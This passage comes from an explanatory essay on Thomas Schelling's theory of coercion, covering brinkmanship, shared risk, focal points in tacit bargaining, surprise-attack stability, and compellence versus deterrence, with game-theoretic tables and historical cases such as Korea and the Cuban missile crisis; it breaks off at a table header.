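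| Stakes | Attacker withdraws if the risk is above | Defender prefers the risk to conceding if it is below | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 9.1% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Conceding costs the defender 3 | 9.1% | 30% | 20.9 points |
| Conceding costs the defender 0.5 | 9.1% | 5% | none |
| The attacker would gain 2 | 16.7% | 10% | none |
| Disaster costs the attacker 20 | 4.8% | 10% | 5.2 points |
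| Disaster costs each side 100 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.01 points |

When disaster is equally bad for both sides and much worse than losing anything in dispute, a window exists only if the defender cares about the ally at least about as much as the attacker does. The tactic therefore suits a government that has more at stake than its opponent. It would have been little help to an American President who cared less about Turkey than the Soviets did.

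Bigger bombs made the threat of certain retaliation less believable, but when the threat is a shared risk, they lower both limits on that risk together. A government that would lose 100 in a war can still use the tactic, but only with risks of around one per cent and less room for error. The calculation also depends on the attacker withdrawing. If the attacker stays whatever happens, a defender who runs the risk once and then concedes has an expected loss of 1 + 9*r*, which is worse than conceding at once.

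### A risk that nobody fully controls

A government can't create a shared risk just by announcing it. If it tells an enemy that it *may* retaliate, it admits that it still has a choice, and the enemy will expect it to choose the safer course. Schelling observed that a government cannot tell the enemy it was two per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is seven per cent ready today. His solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not entirely control. A man who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe because he would drown too, but if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to row.

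Schelling illustrated the purest form of a threat that creates a shared risk with a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins every day, and if the wrong combination comes up, the box starts a total war. Its owner shows the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. He never has to decide on war, so his reluctance to fight doesn't matter. Schelling added that the more automatic the box is, the less dangerous it may be, because the Russians gain nothing by waiting to see whether the owner loses his nerve.

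Real governments do not have such a box. Schelling imagined a European country with a few nuclear weapons that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. It sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a random device that may explode it over Soviet territory. Apart from any damage, the country exposes everyone, including itself, to the risk of a general war.

In "The Manipulation of Risk", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. If the edge is clearly marked, the ground is firm, the air is still and neither man gets dizzy, one of them can walk right up to the edge without frightening the other. He could jump, but nobody believes he would. On loose ground in a gusty wind, each step towards the edge puts both of them in danger. Schelling had already defined brinkmanship this way in 1960, when he described the brink as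 a curved slope that gets steeper as one goes down, and said that no one standing on it can tell exactly how likely he is to slip.

The same chapter of *Arms and Influence* adds a fourth result, "disaster", to the usual win, loss and draw in chess. Disaster leaves both players worse off than losing, and it happens as soon as one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the centre line. Between good players the game never ends in disaster, since one of them would have to cause it knowingly. A player who gets his knight across first keeps the other's queen at home, which is another example of leaving the opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster.

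Schelling then changed the rule. When the queen and knight are both across the line, a referee rolls a die, and one of the six numbers brings disaster. If the pieces are still there after the next move, he rolls again. A player may now cross the line on purpose to frighten the other into retreating, and competent players can end in disaster without either choosing it. The chance of disaster is one in six on the first roll and just over one half across four rolls.

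### Where the chance comes from

Schelling thought governments contained enough uncertainty to serve as the die. A radar may give a false alarm, or a frightened officer may act on his own. He argued that even a calm and orderly government makes decisions imperfectly. What it does in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, whether someone has finished a particular study, and how forcefully one adviser speaks. Officials with delegated authority may not decide as the President would. Secrecy also limits how much anyone can prepare in advance.

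The Cuban missile crisis produced several accidents of this kind. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott describe some in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022). When a U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, because standard procedure on alert required them. Early-warning radars that the Americans had hastily turned south were prone to false alarms.

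Leaders can also add to such dangers deliberately. They can put forces on higher alert, move them closer to the enemy, or let pilots buzz the other side's aircraft by flying very close to them. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling considered buzzing the purest real example of this he knew of in international affairs.

Allies and subordinates are a less predictable source of danger. Pauly and McDermott describe the 1757 siege of Fort William Henry, a British fort in North America, where the French general Montcalm warned the garrison that once his guns opened fire he might not have the time or the power to restrain his Indian allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. But the warriors had come for plunder, and no one had made the terms clear to them. They attacked the British column as it left, killing or wounding dozens. Montcalm really did lack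 control over his allies, as he had warned, so he could not keep his promise of safe passage.

The theory therefore needs a risk that is real enough to frighten the opponent but falls when the opponent complies. A contributor to a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that the theory also assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If statesmen rarely lose control of events, they have little risk to manipulate. The contributor cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who warned that it is dangerous for strategists to rely on abstractions of this sort.

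### Limited war as a threat

Schelling's most practical conclusion was that NATO's forces in Europe deterred the Soviets partly through the risk of general war. Any fighting between the superpowers would raise that risk, whatever either side wanted, and the Soviets knew it. In the usual account, which Dulles also gave in 1957, the forces were there to hold off a small attack and leave any escalation to the Soviets. Schelling thought this left out half of their effect. He compared the forces to a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the enemy crossed one wire after another.

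On this view, a limited war may be worth threatening even for a side that expects to lose it. Threatening a risk of all-out war, rather than the war itself, also leaves room for error. If the United States threatens all-out war and the Soviets go ahead anyway, it must either start that war or back down. If it threatens only a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war when the threat fails. A side that is losing may therefore aim to hold the risk of all-out war at a moderate level above zero, while a more cautious strategist would try to remove it.

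President Kennedy reasoned in much the same way. According to Pauly and McDermott, he wrote to General Norstad, the NATO commander, in October 1961 that the Soviets would not find the nuclear deterrent credible unless they believed NATO would fight at a lower level of violence first. Believing this would make them see how great the danger of escalation was. Kennedy acknowledged in the letter that the Allies would only partly control when and how nuclear weapons were used.

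Actual successes are harder to prove. Schelling judged in a footnote that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 worked precisely because it was risky, but he gave no evidence of what Soviet leaders had thought.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Schram finds that a state which takes the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange into account may need larger conventional forces for deterrence. In his model, conventional forces affect both the balance of power and how long a war lasts, and the war's length affects the chance of such an exchange. The shared-risk argument might otherwise seem to suggest that a nuclear power can get by with small conventional forces, since almost any fighting would carry the risk.

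### A contest of resolve

Attackers, like defenders, can raise the risk. *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* finds that the ability to make probabilistic threats greatly increases an aggressor's bargaining power. A blackmailer can use such threats to extract a steady stream of payments, even if carrying them out would hurt both sides.

When both sides use the tactic, the dispute becomes a contest of resolve, where each raises the shared risk until one gives way. A side's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it will accept rather than concede. In the original game it is 1/11 for the attacker and 1/10 for the defender, so the attacker would have no reason to begin if both knew these numbers. But each side has to guess the other's limit, and each would like to seem more resolved than it is. If they raise the risk a little at a time, the risk will stop rising near the lower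 of the two limits. A dispute between two governments that would each accept a 30 per cent risk is therefore more dangerous than one where the first would accept 50 per cent and the second only 5.

Even this may be too optimistic, because a risk that both sides have already survived no longer affects their decision to continue. Schelling considered a one per cent chance of disaster for each week that the enemy fails to comply. In the attack game, another week of this risk lowers the defender's average payoff by only a tenth of a point, so holding out is worthwhile if the defender thinks the attacker has more than about a one in eleven chance of giving way that week. The attacker can reason in nearly the same way. After ten weeks they have run a total risk of 9.6 per cent, but they face the same choice in the eleventh week as in the first. If both keep holding out, the total reaches 26 per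 cent by the thirtieth week, a risk that neither would have accepted at the start.

A lucky escape does not show that the danger was small. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one round does not show that the game is safe. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba began as a moderate step, but Dixit and colleagues argue that both sides then lost control of the risk. In their model, which uses values drawn from historical accounts, the chance of nuclear war rises as high as 60 per cent. The figure depends heavily on those values, but it shows how dangerous a contest between two resolute sides could become.

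### Does somebody still have to choose?

Pauly and McDermott believe that Schelling's account leaves out the people who make the decisions. A collision or a false alarm does not start a nuclear war by itself, and even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, someone has to decide to respond with another. They would therefore replace the curved slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt, and can still choose whether to climb back up or go further down. Jumping off is no more sensible from a lower ledge than from the top. If leaders always behaved sensibly, they would stop after any accident, their opponents would expect them to stop, and the accident would frighten nobody. The political scientist Robert Powell raised a similar difficulty in 1985.

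An estimate of the risk of disaster depends largely on a judgement about how leaders would respond to an incident, rather than on facts about radars and aircraft. Suppose a confrontation has a 30 per cent chance of producing a serious incident. If leaders would escalate after one incident in three, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If they would escalate after only one in thirty, the risk is 1 per cent, and the attacker in our game can ignore it.

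Pauly and McDermott still think brinkmanship works, because leaders may choose badly. They can panic, seek revenge or misread the enemy, and each side knows this about the other. When the United States warned the Soviet Union against sending troops during the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops".

Much of this is compatible with what Schelling wrote. His list of ways war might begin included panic, madness and misunderstanding as well as mechanical failure. He called the decision to go to war "not entirely predictable", which still allows for someone making it. An attacker deciding whether to withdraw needs to know only the probability of disaster, and its critical risk is 1/11 whether the danger comes from a faulty radar or an angry President.

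The choice may also belong to the other side. Each climber can decide not to jump but cannot decide for his companion. *Brinkmanship*, a set of UC San Diego lecture notes, uses the Six Day War of 1967 as an example of brinkmanship that ended in war. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel then attacked. The Israeli government deliberately chose to attack, but for Egypt the attack was a risk outside its control.

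The two accounts differ over whether a leader can use his own temper as the source of chance. Schelling advised against keeping an enemy guessing about one's motives, since that looks like a bluff, and recommended getting into a situation that one might be unable to escape. Nixon's attempt to seem mad supports Schelling. In October 1969 Nixon sent eighteen B-52s with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. According to Pauly and McDermott, the North Vietnamese thought he was calculating and trying to manipulate them, and they could see that he was withdrawing his troops. The operation was dangerous, because untrained crews loaded some of the bombers and two of the planes flew too close to each other, but the report on its safety was classified, so it could not frighten the North Vietnamese.

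The research on emotion that Pauly and McDermott draw on raises a more serious problem for the calculation. Fear makes people more cautious, but anger makes them more willing to take risks and more confident that they will win. A move meant to frighten an opponent may enrage him instead. Suppose the defender's action is so insulting that humiliation now adds 1 to the attacker's loss from withdrawing. The attacker's critical risk doubles to 2/11, or about 18 per cent, while the defender still will not accept more than 10 per cent. The action meant to exploit the window has therefore closed it, because no risk the defender will accept is now high enough to make the attacker withdraw.

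## Bargaining without words and the fear of surprise attack, 1957 to 1966

Two governments at war may both want to keep the war from becoming nuclear. To do that they need to limit the fighting, but they may be unable to negotiate limits because neither trusts the other's word or because an offer to talk would look weak. In a 1957 essay, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that they can often reach an understanding anyway, through their actions and what each expects of the other. He called this tacit bargaining.

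Schelling began with people who have no conflict. A man who loses his wife in a department store tries to think of the obvious place to meet. She will go wherever she thinks he will look for her, so guessing where she would like to go is not enough. They need a place that each expects the other to expect, which he called a focal point. Precedent, symmetry or even a whim can make a place stand out, but both people must notice it and it must be unique, so the lost-and-found counter doesn't help if the store has several.

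### Heads, tails and Grand Central Station

Schelling put some puzzles to what he called an "unscientific sample" of about forty people. In each puzzle, the players win only if they give the same answer without talking to each other.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
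| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Choose where to meet in New York | Grand Central Station, at the information booth | More than half |
| Choose when to meet there | Noon | Nearly all |

Two people picked at random from the first row would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. The fourth row is more impressive because two players would still match about one time in six, even though they could choose from infinitely many numbers.

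Schelling then gave the players different preferences. If both said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although it meant a smaller prize for them. Random pairs of these players would have matched 58 per cent of the time, only a little more than the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins, though Schelling thought they had done much better than chance.

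A map puzzle gave a clearer result. Each player acted as one of two commanders and drew the line that their troops would occupy. The troops would clash if the two commanders' lines overlapped or left a gap. Twenty-eight players drew the line along the river, and the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

These were informal questionnaires, and Schelling suspected that so many respondents chose Grand Central because he had found them in New Haven, on the railway line to New York. He also had no comparison group that saw the same choices without the labels. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that from 1994 onwards other researchers repeatedly confirmed his results for players whose interests don't conflict. The results for players with opposed interests have held up less well.

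Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this by asking pairs of players to choose between two options labelled X and Y. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When a match on X paid one player $5.10 and a match on Y paid the other $5.10, only 52 per cent chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, which is worse than tossing coins. According to Isoni and colleagues, players who would earn the extra ten cents from X chose it less often than their partners did. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more, and they matched a little under half the time.

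Higher stakes do not seem to help either. When Parravano and Poulsen (2015) raised the prizes, players whose interests agreed matched more often on the prominent label, but players whose interests conflicted did not. However, *Focal Points and Payoff Information* finds that labels help more when players do not know each other's exact payoffs, as is usually the case for governments.

In these experiments, the players choose once and simultaneously. Enemies at war can watch each other for months and adjust, so they may settle on a conspicuous line even if they would have missed it on a single try. But a single mistake may end some limits. If a government wrongly guesses that its enemy will tolerate "a little" poison gas, both armies may end up using as much as they can.

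### Why limits gather at conspicuous lines

Focal points also matter to bargainers who can talk. Someone demanding 60 per cent who comes down to 50 can plausibly stop there. If he comes down to 49, Schelling observed, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can be expected to make a stand there, but if they retreat a mile beyond it, they have no obvious place to stop.

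Schelling applied this to war in chapter 4 of *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. His example was poison gas, which neither side used in the Second World War. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban. But enemies who could only guess at each other's proposals were unlikely to choose the same one of these rules, or to agree on exactly where its line fell. A complete ban was easier to reach because "no gas" needs no explanation.

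The European countries in the war had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons. Either side could have broken the agreement, and Schelling thought each held back mainly because it feared the other would reply with gas. That fear gave them a reason to keep to some limit, and the simplicity of a complete ban helps explain why they kept to that one.

He made the same argument about nuclear weapons. A government that may use ten has no obvious reason to stop at ten, and one that may bomb a bridge over the Yalu River will find the next target almost as tempting. When some of his contemporaries called it sentimental to distinguish a small nuclear bomb from the same weight of ordinary explosive, Schelling replied that everybody knows the difference, and that this is enough to make the distinction matter. If every government believes that war becomes far more dangerous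 once someone uses a nuclear weapon, each will be reluctant to go first and will expect the others to be reluctant too. The same belief could make the war harder to control if someone did use one.

This was another reason to doubt Dulles's plan to retaliate at places of America's own choosing. An attack on one country at least suggests that the fighting might stay there. If the retaliation falls somewhere else, the enemy has to guess what limits the retaliator has in mind, and may have very little time to do so.

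### Korea

Schelling's main example was the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American and other troops under United Nations command drove the invaders back towards the Chinese border, and that autumn China sent in its own army. The soldiers fought as fiercely as in either world war. But the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb targets across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and Manchuria. The Communist side did not bomb South Korea, not even the vital area around Pusan. It left American bases in Japan alone and attacked American ships only with guns on the shore.

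Both sides could easily recognise these limits. The Yalu was a river as well as a national border. The 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas before the war, was an arbitrary line, but it was on everyone's map and the fighting reached a stalemate near it. The main alternative was the narrow "waist" of the peninsula further north. Schelling thought either army could have moved there without seeming to intend to go further.

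These facts show where each side stopped, but not why. The United States had good reason to fear a wider war with the Soviet Union, whatever the shape of the Korean border. Schelling offered some idea of where to look for limits, but he did not claim to know how often enemies would manage to agree on them in this way. He admitted that the Korean War and the absence of gas in the Second World War were better evidence that war could be limited than anything in his theory.

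The two sides were much worse at telling each other what would make them fight. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, described a defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, but added that the United States had obligations to such countries through the United Nations. Schelling wrote that the Communist governments may have concluded that America would stay out, but he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced them. He also doubted that anyone in May 1950 could have predicted the American decision to intervene. Washington intervened in stages, first with the military advisers already there, then with bombing, then reinforcements, and finally a major war effort.

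That autumn the Americans also missed a warning. China tried to tell them that it would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea, as the political scientist Allen Whiting later documented. They either did not understand the warning or did not believe it. Schelling was sure that they would not have spread out their forces so vulnerably if they had understood and believed it.

China's army then entered Korea in secret, which made it harder for the Americans to change their minds. Schelling suggested that if a large Chinese force had appeared openly and early, near Pyongyang for example, the UN command might have been content with what it had already won. Surprise gave the Chinese a great advantage in battle, but their army could not deter an enemy that did not know it was there. Schelling thought the secrecy was probably a mistake, unless China was determined to keep all of North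 Korea Communist, in which case the two sides may have had nothing to agree on.

The war's most lasting limit was on the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling argued that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong reason to use some in Korea, even without a military need, so that people would see them as ordinary weapons. Because it did not, their first use in any later war would be more of a shock. In his 2008 preface, Schelling counted five or six wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the war the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. He called the taboo on using them "an asset to be treasured".

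### Replying in the same idiom

In the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling noticed that when a government breaks a limit, its opponent tends to reply in kind. If the Soviets restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington thought first of restricting the travel of Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fishing rights. He compared this to farmers who punish a dog for killing a chicken by tying the dead bird round its neck. Some other punishment would make the dog just as uncomfortable, but the dog might not connect it with the chicken.

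A reply in the same idiom as the provocation, as Schelling put it, shows what it is answering and suggests where the exchange could end. In late 1964 Syrian artillery, which had often traded fire with Israeli outposts, shelled civilians. Israel had always answered with ground fire, but this time it sent aircraft. Schelling had heard that the Israelis wanted to answer a serious break with routine by breaking a routine of their own. They accepted the risk of a wider war, since Syria could have treated the air attack as a new offence instead of an answer to the shelling.

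Some escalations are not messages of this kind. China seems to have entered the Korean War to stop the Americans from conquering the North, not to punish them for any particular act, and no carefully matched reply would have stopped them. Governments may also break the pattern on purpose to shock an opponent, but Schelling pointed out that they can do so only because the pattern exists.

### When waiting stops being safe

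Even a well-understood limit will not last if one side thinks it is about to lose everything to a surprise attack. Schelling examined this danger in a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to shoot.

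Schelling modeled this as a game between two countries, each of which chooses whether to wait or strike. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| **A strikes** | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In this game each country wants to do the same as the other, whereas in Chicken each driver wants to do the opposite. If B waits, A gets 1 by waiting and only 0.5 by striking, so peace is better for A than a successful surprise attack. If B strikes, A gets 0 by striking too and −0.5 by waiting. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both waiting or both striking, and both countries prefer the first.

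Suppose A thinks B will strike with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* = 1 − 1.5*q* if it waits and 0.5(1 − *q*) if it strikes. These payoffs are equal when *q* = 1/2, so A should wait as long as it thinks an attack is less likely than not.

Each country can therefore be quite suspicious of the other without attacking, but it can tolerate less suspicion as surprise becomes more valuable. If striking first is worth *h* and being struck is worth −*h*, waiting is better only when *q* is below 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.9, A should strike once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of attack, and with *h* at 0.99, more than a 1 per cent chance. Even then, both countries would prefer peace to a successful attack.

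Schelling asked whether fear could also build on itself, as it seems to with the burglar. He supposed that each country might attack by mistake or in a fit of madness even after deciding to wait, and that both knew the chance of this. If the chance is 20 per cent for each, both waiting is worth 0.64 to A, while striking is worth only 0.4. The same is true for B, and each knows that the other has no reason to strike, so "he thinks that I think" adds nothing to the danger. If the chance is 80 per cent for each, both strike at once. If it is 80 per cent for B and 20 per cent for A, A strikes to protect itself, and B, knowing this, strikes as well.

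So among calm players who know the odds, fear has no effect until it passes the limit, and then it makes war certain. A small suspicion can grow only if fear makes each side more likely to attack without deliberately deciding to. A nervous householder is more likely to pull the trigger, and the burglar, seeing that he is nervous, becomes nervous too. A government may react similarly by setting its warning system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely.

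In a simplified version, the outcome depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each starts with a 5 per cent chance of striking and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point it sees in the other's chance of striking. Each sees the other at 5 per cent and rises to 7.5, then sees 7.5 and rises to 8.75, and so on until both settle at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 50 per cent, where even a calm government in the original game would gain nothing by waiting. If each adds a full point, the danger keeps growing until one side strikes.

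A country can gain by losing its ability to surprise the other. Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and A has a 20 per cent chance. A's expected payoff is 0.2 if it strikes and 0.12 if it waits, so it prefers to strike. B expects this and strikes too, and both get 0. If A's forces could not achieve surprise, A would gain nothing by striking first and would wait. B could then wait as well, and the expected payoffs would be 0.08 for A and 0.56 for B. Schelling compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

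### Forces that can wait

The value of striking first depends largely on what weapons each side has and where it keeps them. Chapter 6 of *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), illustrates this with the railways of 1914, which could carry a whole army to the frontier within days. Whichever army got there first had a great advantage. Once a country had started to mobilise, it was dangerous to stop, and its preparations for defence looked just like preparations for attack. Full mobilisation by Russia threatened Germany, but if Russia mobilised only against Austria, it could not switch to full mobilisation later and would be exposed to a German attack. Schelling thought it would have been very different if the countries had been islands, since an invader would have had to cross the sea in vulnerable ships.

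Schelling found the same problem in the bombers of the 1950s. When warned of an attack, they had to take off to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and head for their targets in case the war was real. If their commanders recalled them, they landed with tired crews and little fuel, less ready and more vulnerable than before. A leader whose bombers were in the air would therefore feel pressure to attack. Israel faced a slower version of this problem, because its army was mostly reservists whom the economy could not spare for long. Once it had mobilised, it would have to choose between striking early, as it did in 1967, and waiting to see whether both sides could stand down.

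A government can protect its power to retaliate in two ways. It can improve its warning systems so that it can launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive, or it can put them in submarines and hardened silos where they can survive an attack. Schelling much preferred the second. A force that has to react within fifteen minutes may deter an enemy very well, but every doubtful alarm forces its owner to risk starting a war by mistake or losing its missiles. The owner of a force that can survive has time to find out what happened. The enemy knows this, so he has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too. Wohlstetter had wanted such forces for the United States, and Schelling's argument implies that each side should also want the other to have them.

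It also led him to the odd conclusion that a disarmament treaty could make a surprise attack harder by allowing more missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A treaty that allowed each side 200 missiles would leave both almost able to disarm the other, while one that allowed 800 would leave each with only a third of the missiles it needed to do so. But more weapons also mean more chances of an accident. Schelling acknowledged this conflict and held that a government should have enough secure weapons to be able to doubt an alarm.

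If both sides had such forces, he wrote, they could safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." They would also find it harder to frighten each other. Some strategists regretted the change from bombers to missiles that were always ready, because bombers could take off noisily in a crisis to show that a government was serious. Schelling replied that such a display impresses an enemy only if it is costly or dangerous, so governments could not make it safe and keep its effect. He even saw some benefit in a little instability, because it can make rivals more careful, just as people who might otherwise squabble sit still in a canoe.

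## The power to hurt and the difference between deterring and compelling, 1966

In his earlier essays, Schelling had mostly asked how a government can make a threat believable. He opened *Arms and Influence* with the more basic question of how the ability to harm people gives a government power over them. The first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), separates two uses of military strength, brute force and coercion. An army uses brute force when it seizes a town or destroys the troops defending it, and it can do this without the enemy's cooperation. Threatening to burn the town unless the inhabitants pay tribute is coercion, which works only if they decide to pay.

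### Brute force and the power to hurt

Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. A policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a hold that hurts only while the man resists.

Whether brute force succeeds depends on the enemy's strength, and opposing strengths can cancel out because two armies cannot both overcome each other. But two countries can both hurt each other terribly, and neither suffers less because the other is suffering too. The power to hurt depends on what the enemy values, so it works only on a victim with something to lose. A driver can make others give way by risking a collision, but Schelling noted that this will not work against an unmanned vehicle.

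The same violence can serve as brute force or as coercion. American soldiers used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided villages to make the Comanches behave. A single air raid can do both. German bombs gave Londoners in 1940 a reason to flee or stay away from work. Churchill would not surrender over a few casualties, but he had to worry about the lost work, as he did about damaged railways.

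Coercion also depends on the mix of conflicting and shared interests that Schelling saw in deterrence. An enemy who enjoyed his victim's pain more than anything he could get by sparing him would inflict it rather than bargain.

The power to hurt works best when the threatener holds it in reserve. A kidnapper who kills his hostage can no longer demand a ransom. Genghis Khan at first exterminated the peoples he conquered, but later learned to march captive women, children and old men in front of his army so that they would die first if anyone resisted. In 1847 American troops shelled Vera Cruz into submission, then captured Mexico City with little brutality. The Mexicans knew from Vera Cruz what could happen to their capital, and the American government traded it for everything it wanted from the war. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged, but Schelling insisted that violence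 had made the Danes submit.

### Hurting an enemy before defeating him

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a country at war with a country of similar strength usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict mass harm on the enemy's civilians. In the First World War, the Germans could not have bayoneted French civilians by the million without first breaking through the Allied lines. In the Second World War, Hitler's V-2 rockets flew over the lines, but they carried too little explosive to coerce Britain.

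Schelling saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the great exception. He thought destroying two industrial cities had little military value compared with the shock it caused, and that the political target at Hiroshima was "the survivors in Tokyo", who had to expect more bombs. The bombings show clearly how an attack on one city can threaten a whole country. They are weaker evidence that a government can coerce an undefeated enemy. Japan was already nearly defenceless, American forces had fought their way across the Pacific to bring it within range, and the Soviet Union declared war on it between the two bombings.

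Many of Schelling's contemporaries wrote that humanity could now, for the first time, destroy itself. He replied that the United States could have killed the defenceless Japanese with ordinary bombs, blockade and disease, or even with ice picks. Nuclear weapons made it possible to kill on that scale in hours, before anyone had time to reconsider and before either side had won. Even a country that was losing a war could now destroy its enemy's population, which previously only the winner could do.

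In earlier wars, the victor could wait until after the surrender to spare the enemy's population. If each side can destroy the other's cities on the first day, both have to hold back while they are still fighting. In June 1962 McNamara proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should attack military forces and spare cities, to give the enemy a reason to spare American ones. He described this as close to the way armies had always fought. Schelling liked the proposal but thought the description quite wrong, because armies had fought other armies only when they could not get at anything more valuable, whereas McNamara wanted to keep Soviet cities intact as hostages.

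A government can deter an enemy by threatening to hurt him or by convincing him that his attack would fail. Later writers call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. The military historian Tami Davis Biddle points out in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for soldiers and officials, that NATO used both in Europe. If deterrence fails, tanks that were meant to deter an invasion can still resist it, but killing a hundred million Russians in retaliation would not stop an attack that had already happened.

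### Making an opponent act

Late in "The Art of Commitment", Schelling needed a name for a threat meant to make an opponent act or stop acting. He rejected "coercion" because it included deterrence, and "compulsion" because its adjective, "compulsive", already meant something else. He settled on "compellence" as the best he could do. Not everyone uses the word as he did. Biddle found that a draft of the American armed forces' main doctrine used it to mean brute force.

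Compellence usually requires the threatener to move first. A man who parks his car across a road can wait, because a collision will happen only if another driver hits him. A driver who wants him to move must drive at him, fast enough to be unable to stop but slowly enough to give him time to start his engine and move. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows only that it will not retreat. To make the enemy retreat, it would have to set fire to the grass behind itself with the wind blowing towards the enemy.

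A compellent threat also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand indefinitely, but someone told to leave without a deadline can always put it off until tomorrow. The deadline must also give the target enough time to comply. Schelling observed that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month.

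A demand meant to compel is often less clear than one meant to deter. "Stop where you are" needs no explanation, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. Everyone understood what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to defend. If it had marched into East Berlin to make the Soviets give way, nobody could have said how far they had to yield to satisfy it. Applying pressure to the activity the demand concerns helps make the demand clear. If the Soviets wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, they would do better to harass its planes on that route than over the Pacific.

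To deter, a threatener promises harm *if* the target acts, but to compel, he often has to inflict harm *until* the target acts, because he may have no other way to show that he is serious. He therefore needs a kind of harm he can keep up. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him reveal where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and the pirate's mate laughs because the captive couldn't tell them anything if they cut his throat.

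Suppose that in the attack game the attacker has already taken the ally, gaining 1, and the defender has lost 1. The defender starts a blockade that lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2 a week and its own by 0.1. The attacker should leave at once if it expects the blockade to last more than five weeks. The defender would rather give up the ally than keep up the blockade for more than ten. The blockade can work only if the attacker believes that the defender will persist. Both sides lose more with each week of doubt, whereas neither would have lost anything if a deterrent threat had succeeded.

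Giving in to a threat meant to compel is also more embarrassing than obeying one meant to deter. Someone who is deterred does nothing, and can say he never meant to act. The Soviet Union could always deny that it had wanted to invade Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway.

In the blockade example, if humiliation adds 1 to the cost of leaving, the attacker will leave only if it expects the blockade to last more than ten weeks, which is longer than the defender is willing to continue it. A private or slightly vague demand may reduce the humiliation, but the target may then not understand what to do.

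Deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart in practice. A threat meant to stop something the opponent is already doing has most of the difficulties of compellence, even if the side making it thinks of it as deterrence. Once two armies are fighting over the same ground, it may hardly matter which of them held it first.

### "One more step and I shoot"

Schelling illustrated the need for assurances with a gunman who says, "One more step and I shoot." The other man has no reason to stop unless he believes stopping will save him. Suppose he gains 1 by taking the step safely and loses 10 if the gunman shoots him.

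| Chance of a shot if he steps | Chance of a shot if he stops | Average result of stepping | Average result of stopping | Better choice |
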